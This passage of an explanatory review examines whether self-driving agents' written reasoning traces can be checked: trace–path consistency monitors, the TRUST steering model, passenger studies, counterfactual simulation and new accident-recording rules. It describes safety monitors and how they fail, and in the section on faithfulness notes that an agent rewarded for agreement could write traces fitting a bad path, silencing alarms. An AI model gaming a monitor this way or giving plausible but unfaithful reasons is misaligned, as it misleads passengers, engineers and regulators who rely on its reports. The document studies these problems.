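| Phrases and rules | None | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Positions only | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | not measured |
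| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | not measured |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Lane information helped every language model, mainly by reducing false alarms. But of the checkers Yu and colleagues timed, the accurate ones were far too slow to check every plan. Jev was almost fast enough, but nearly half of its alarms were false.

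When used as a safety warning, the lane-aware checker with Claude Opus 5.5 flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories and 18 of the 91 safe ones. Better language models cannot remove most of the unnecessary warnings, because 19 of the safe trajectories did contradict their traces. For example, a car that stays in its lane after announcing a lane change may still be safe. A simple program that didn't use the trace did worse. It warned whenever another road user was within the area the car could reach in two seconds, and it flagged four of the nine unsafe trajectories and 33 of the safe ones. The trace therefore seems to add useful information, though Yu and colleagues note that more advanced safety monitors might do better than this program.

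Unnecessary warnings would be a serious problem if each one made the car brake. If one plan in 1,000 were unsafe and the checker's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 250 safe plans for each unsafe plan it found. Asking the agent to plan again would be less disruptive than braking. The checker could also wait for two alarms in a row. With Qwen3.5-4B, waiting raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but cut the share of contradictions found from 88% to 60%. Yu and colleagues tested the checker on recorded plans, so nobody yet knows whether acting on its alarms would prevent accidents.

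### Why the check does not require faithfulness

Comparing the trace with the path can reveal errors even if the trace had no influence on the path. If the trace includes a decision to stop and the path continues, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose the path is unsafe in 5% of scenes and the trace is wrong in 10%, with independent errors. In 1,000 scenes, 50 paths are unsafe, and the trace is correct and contradicts the path in 45 of those cases. The comparison also produces 95 false alarms, in which the path is safe and the trace is wrong.

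If the path always follows the trace, a wrong trace produces a matching wrong path, and comparing the two won't reveal the error. The check is therefore most useful when the trace and the path go wrong for different reasons, but a faithful explanation requires them to depend on the same reasons. A trace that guides the path can still expose mistakes in carrying out a decision, such as a car rolling over the line after a decision to stop.

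This is another reason to be cautious about NVIDIA's reward for agreement. If the agent earns the reward by writing a trace that fits a bad path, the alarms stop without the driving becoming any safer.

A consistency check also misses unsafe plans that match their traces. If an agent overlooks a cyclist, it may write that the lane is clear and plan to keep its speed. An agent can also slow down for a pedestrian, as described in its trace, but not enough. Yu and colleagues picked another 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, all with reliable traces, and five matched their traces.

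Another gap is that the test of the checker left out unreliable traces, which came with eight of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the original collection. A car has no annotators to identify such traces, so a second program would have to judge whether each trace is reliable.

### Catching a wrong reason as the agent writes it

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) present TRUST, a program that uses the camera images and the words the agent has written so far to predict whether the finished trace will be correct. To build the training data, they had Alpamayo 1.5 write six traces for each scene and kept the scenes in which the traces contradicted each other. Claude Opus 5 judged which traces were correct. They then trained TRUST, a separate model with 4 billion parameters, on 49,303 of these traces.

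TRUST agreed with the judge on 88.9% of 730 new traces, compared with 75.9% for a program that always predicted "correct". It flagged 86% of the wrong traces and 10% of the correct ones. At the same rates, it would leave about 97 of the 150 traces that Yu and colleagues collected unflagged, and only seven of those would be unreliable. That estimate may be optimistic, because TRUST's accuracy depends on the judge. When a different language model judged traces from 100 of the scenes, TRUST flagged only 71% of the wrong ones.

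TRUST can also steer the agent towards a better trace. When its predicted probability of a correct trace falls below a threshold, it scores the ten most likely next tokens. It multiplies the agent's probability for each token by

exp(β(g − ḡ)),

where g is the predicted log-odds of a correct trace if the agent writes that token, ḡ is the average for the ten tokens, and β is 15 for Alpamayo. Suppose the agent gives "green" a probability of 60% and "red" 40%, and TRUST predicts a 50% chance of a correct trace after "green" and 55% after "red". The log-odds differ by 0.2, so "red" gains a factor of e³ ≈ 20 and its probability rises to 93%. A small difference in the prediction can therefore reverse the agent's choice.

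Steering raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%. Its effect on driving is less clear. Karnik and colleagues report that collisions fell by 30%, from 46 to 32, in 300 difficult AlpaSim scenes. But across all 888 scenes, collisions fell only from 144 to 136, so they rose from 98 to 104 in the other 588.

A scene counted as difficult if the original agent had strayed more than 30 m from the recorded path. An agent that did badly in a scene partly by chance would tend to do better there on a second attempt, even without steering. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because choosing the best of four unsteered traces did not reduce collisions in the same scenes. General caution may explain some of it, since the steered agent wrote more than twice as many statements about braking.

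Steering improves an agent's actions only if the agent acts on what it says. Karnik and colleagues also tested TRUST on DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding an object rose from 69% to 90%, but the share of tasks completed went from 78.9% to 78.3%. Steering also takes time. Each planning step with Alpamayo took 2.27 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, during which a car moving at 15 m/s travels 34 m. Using TRUST only to raise an alarm would avoid most of this delay.

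### How passengers react to wrong explanations

In Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, 232 people in the United States watched simulated drives from inside a self-driving car. Each person saw nine situations three times. The car drove identically each time, but its spoken and written explanation changed. In one situation, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". A second version mentioned a cyclist instead of the pedestrian, and a third also claimed that the car was merging right. The table shows average ratings from 0 to 10 and the share of people who would rather rely on the car than take control:

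| Measure | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

When the car braked correctly but gave a wrong reason, people's confidence in the driving fell by 1.5 points. It fell further when the car misstated its action and the stated action would have caused an accident. People may have been sensible to rate the same driving differently, though Kaufman and colleagues found this surprising. A car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may have a perception fault that could matter on another day. How much the mistake reveals depends on whether the explanation faithfully reflects how the car made its decision. If a separate component writes the explanation,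 its mistakes reveal little about the driving.

The study had no version without explanations, so it cannot show whether correct explanations are better than none. Participants saw the same drive three times, which made the errors easy to notice. Most were young (average age 23.6), and none was in a moving car.

Errors in an explanation are more dangerous when passengers cannot see them, as when an agent says it braked for a pedestrian who was there but did not influence the braking. That explanation would have counted as correct in this study. Kaufman and colleagues also cite research on another kind of AI system, in which non-experts tended to accept wrong explanations without checking them. An agent that describes the scene accurately could therefore gain more trust than its driving deserves.

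### Finding causes by changing the history

An investigator can also look for causes without asking the agent. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, do this with a method called CEMA. In one of their examples, another vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. CEMA explains the lane change in three steps:

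1. Roll back: Return the simulated scene to a moment before the lane change, usually a few seconds earlier.
2. Simulate: Let the scene continue 100 times. The other vehicles behave differently each time, according to a model of what they might plausibly do, and the car responds.
3. Compare: Find out what distinguishes the runs with a lane change from those without one.

To find the purpose of the lane change, CEMA compares the average results of the two groups of runs, such as travel time and collisions. The main difference here was that the car reached its destination sooner. To find what triggered the lane change, CEMA uses a simple statistical model to predict it from the other vehicles' behaviour. The important factors were that the other vehicle had cut in and was slowing down. A text generator then turns these findings into sentences.

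CEMA's answers agreed with experts' explanations in four traffic situations, and it still found the main causes when Gyevnar and colleagues increased the number of vehicles in the first situation to 20. But its second kind of answer relies on correlation across the simulated runs. If the other vehicle always slows down when it turns right, CEMA cannot easily distinguish whether the slowing or the turn matters. Separating them would require changing one while keeping the other fixed.

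In the user study, 54 people wrote their own explanations of the car's behaviour, and another 200 then rated CEMA's explanations and the best human ones. When the raters did not know which explanations were CEMA's, they rated CEMA's about 0.2 points higher than the human ones on a five-point scale. Trust in self-driving cars was also slightly higher among people who had already seen the explanations, but they had seen both kinds, so the study cannot show which kind raised it. Several participants disliked the car's riskier decisions, and an explanation should not necessarily change their minds.

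*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called AXIS, which lets a language model choose what to simulate. The model can remove a vehicle, add one or make one act differently at a chosen time. It can run more simulations based on the results before writing an explanation. In ten driving situations, AXIS raised the explanations' correctness scores by at least 7.7% for all five language models tested. Another language model assigned the scores, so they don't show how useful the explanations are to people.

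### Two explanations of one accident

Suppose an agent is driving a car at 15 m/s with a lorry 12 m behind. The agent writes "Slow down because the pedestrian is approaching the crossing" and brakes at 8 m/s². The lorry hits the car. The recording shows a pedestrian near the crossing and a van 45 m ahead whose brake lights had just come on.

The stated reason matches the scene and sounds sensible. An engineer who relied on it might conclude that the agent is too nervous around pedestrians. To check, she restores the scene from two seconds before the braking and runs each altered history 100 times with different random numbers. The results might look like this:

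| Change to the history | Runs in which the car brakes hard | Runs in which the lorry hits it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 95 |
| No pedestrian | 93 | 93 |
| Van's brake lights stay off | 6 | 6 |
| Braking limited to 3 m/s² | 0 | 0 |

The agent had braked for the van, and the pedestrian made almost no difference. The last row follows from the stopping distances. In the recording, the lorry driver took one second to react and then braked at 5 m/s², so the lorry needed 15 + 22.5 = 37.5 m to stop. The car stopped after 14.1 m, which left the lorry only 26.1 m to stop in. At 3 m/s², the car would have stopped after 37.5 m, still short of the van's position, and the lorry would have had 49.5 m.

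To determine whether gentler braking would have prevented this accident, the engineer has to keep the lorry driver's actual reaction time, because the question is a retrospective counterfactual. CEMA would instead sample new behaviour for the lorry in each run, which is suitable for finding out what tends to make the car brake, but not for determining what would have happened on this occasion.

The trace can still suggest hypotheses for the engineer to test in simulation. If it had mentioned a dog that was not there, she would know to test what the agent had mistaken for one. She could also replace the trace and see whether the car still braked.

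Simulation has its own weaknesses. A vision-language-action model needs realistic camera images for every altered history, whereas the system that CEMA explained plans from the positions of other vehicles. The result also depends on how well the simulator predicts other people's reactions. Computing time is less of an obstacle. At Alpamayo-R1's speed, 100 five-second runs with ten plans a second would take about eight minutes, plus the time to generate the images.

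### What the rules require

An investigator can replay an accident only if the car has recorded enough of it. The main international rules have not fully taken effect. A United Nations forum voted in June 2026 for a regulation on automated driving systems. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026. A parallel set of rules, described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, takes effect only where countries write it into their own law.

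Under the regulation's main requirements, manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report its performance on the road, and the car must record safety-relevant data (UN News, 2026). The rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

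The recorder logs the time of events such as switching the system on or off. Around a collision, it also stores the car's motion and sensor information, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. An April 2026 correction to the draft regulation would require camera images from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

None of these descriptions mentions requiring a written reason for each decision. Such a requirement would fit poorly with rules that must also cover cars without a language model. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir describes the regulation as technology-neutral.

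Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how an approved car drives itself. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, explains that the car's recorder can confirm whether the system was driving when an accident happened. If it was, the entity would be liable instead of the person in the driving seat. The recorder helps establish who was in control and what happened without the agent having to give a reason.

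Seven seconds of images may be enough to replay the last decisions before a crash, since Alpamayo-R1 uses only about two seconds of past motion. To reproduce those decisions, an investigator would also need the exact software version, the same random numbers, and good enough images from every camera the agent used. The images would not include a mistake made ten seconds before the crash, such as choosing the wrong lane.

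Manufacturers could easily store the reasoning traces as well, because ten traces a second of 40 tokens each come to roughly 6 MB an hour, far less than video. But a court might treat a stored trace as an admission of fault, even if the trace doesn't reflect why the car acted as it did. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that explanations can be plausible but unfaithful, so anyone who presents a trace as evidence, or uses one to support a safety case, should also present tests of whether it influenced the car.

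Regulators have begun to consider what end-to-end systems need beyond a recorder. According to a working document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the new regulation has no explicit requirements for the quality of training data. An agent that learns to write reasons is trained partly on explanations written by people and language models, so a future requirement could also cover how accurate those explanations must be.
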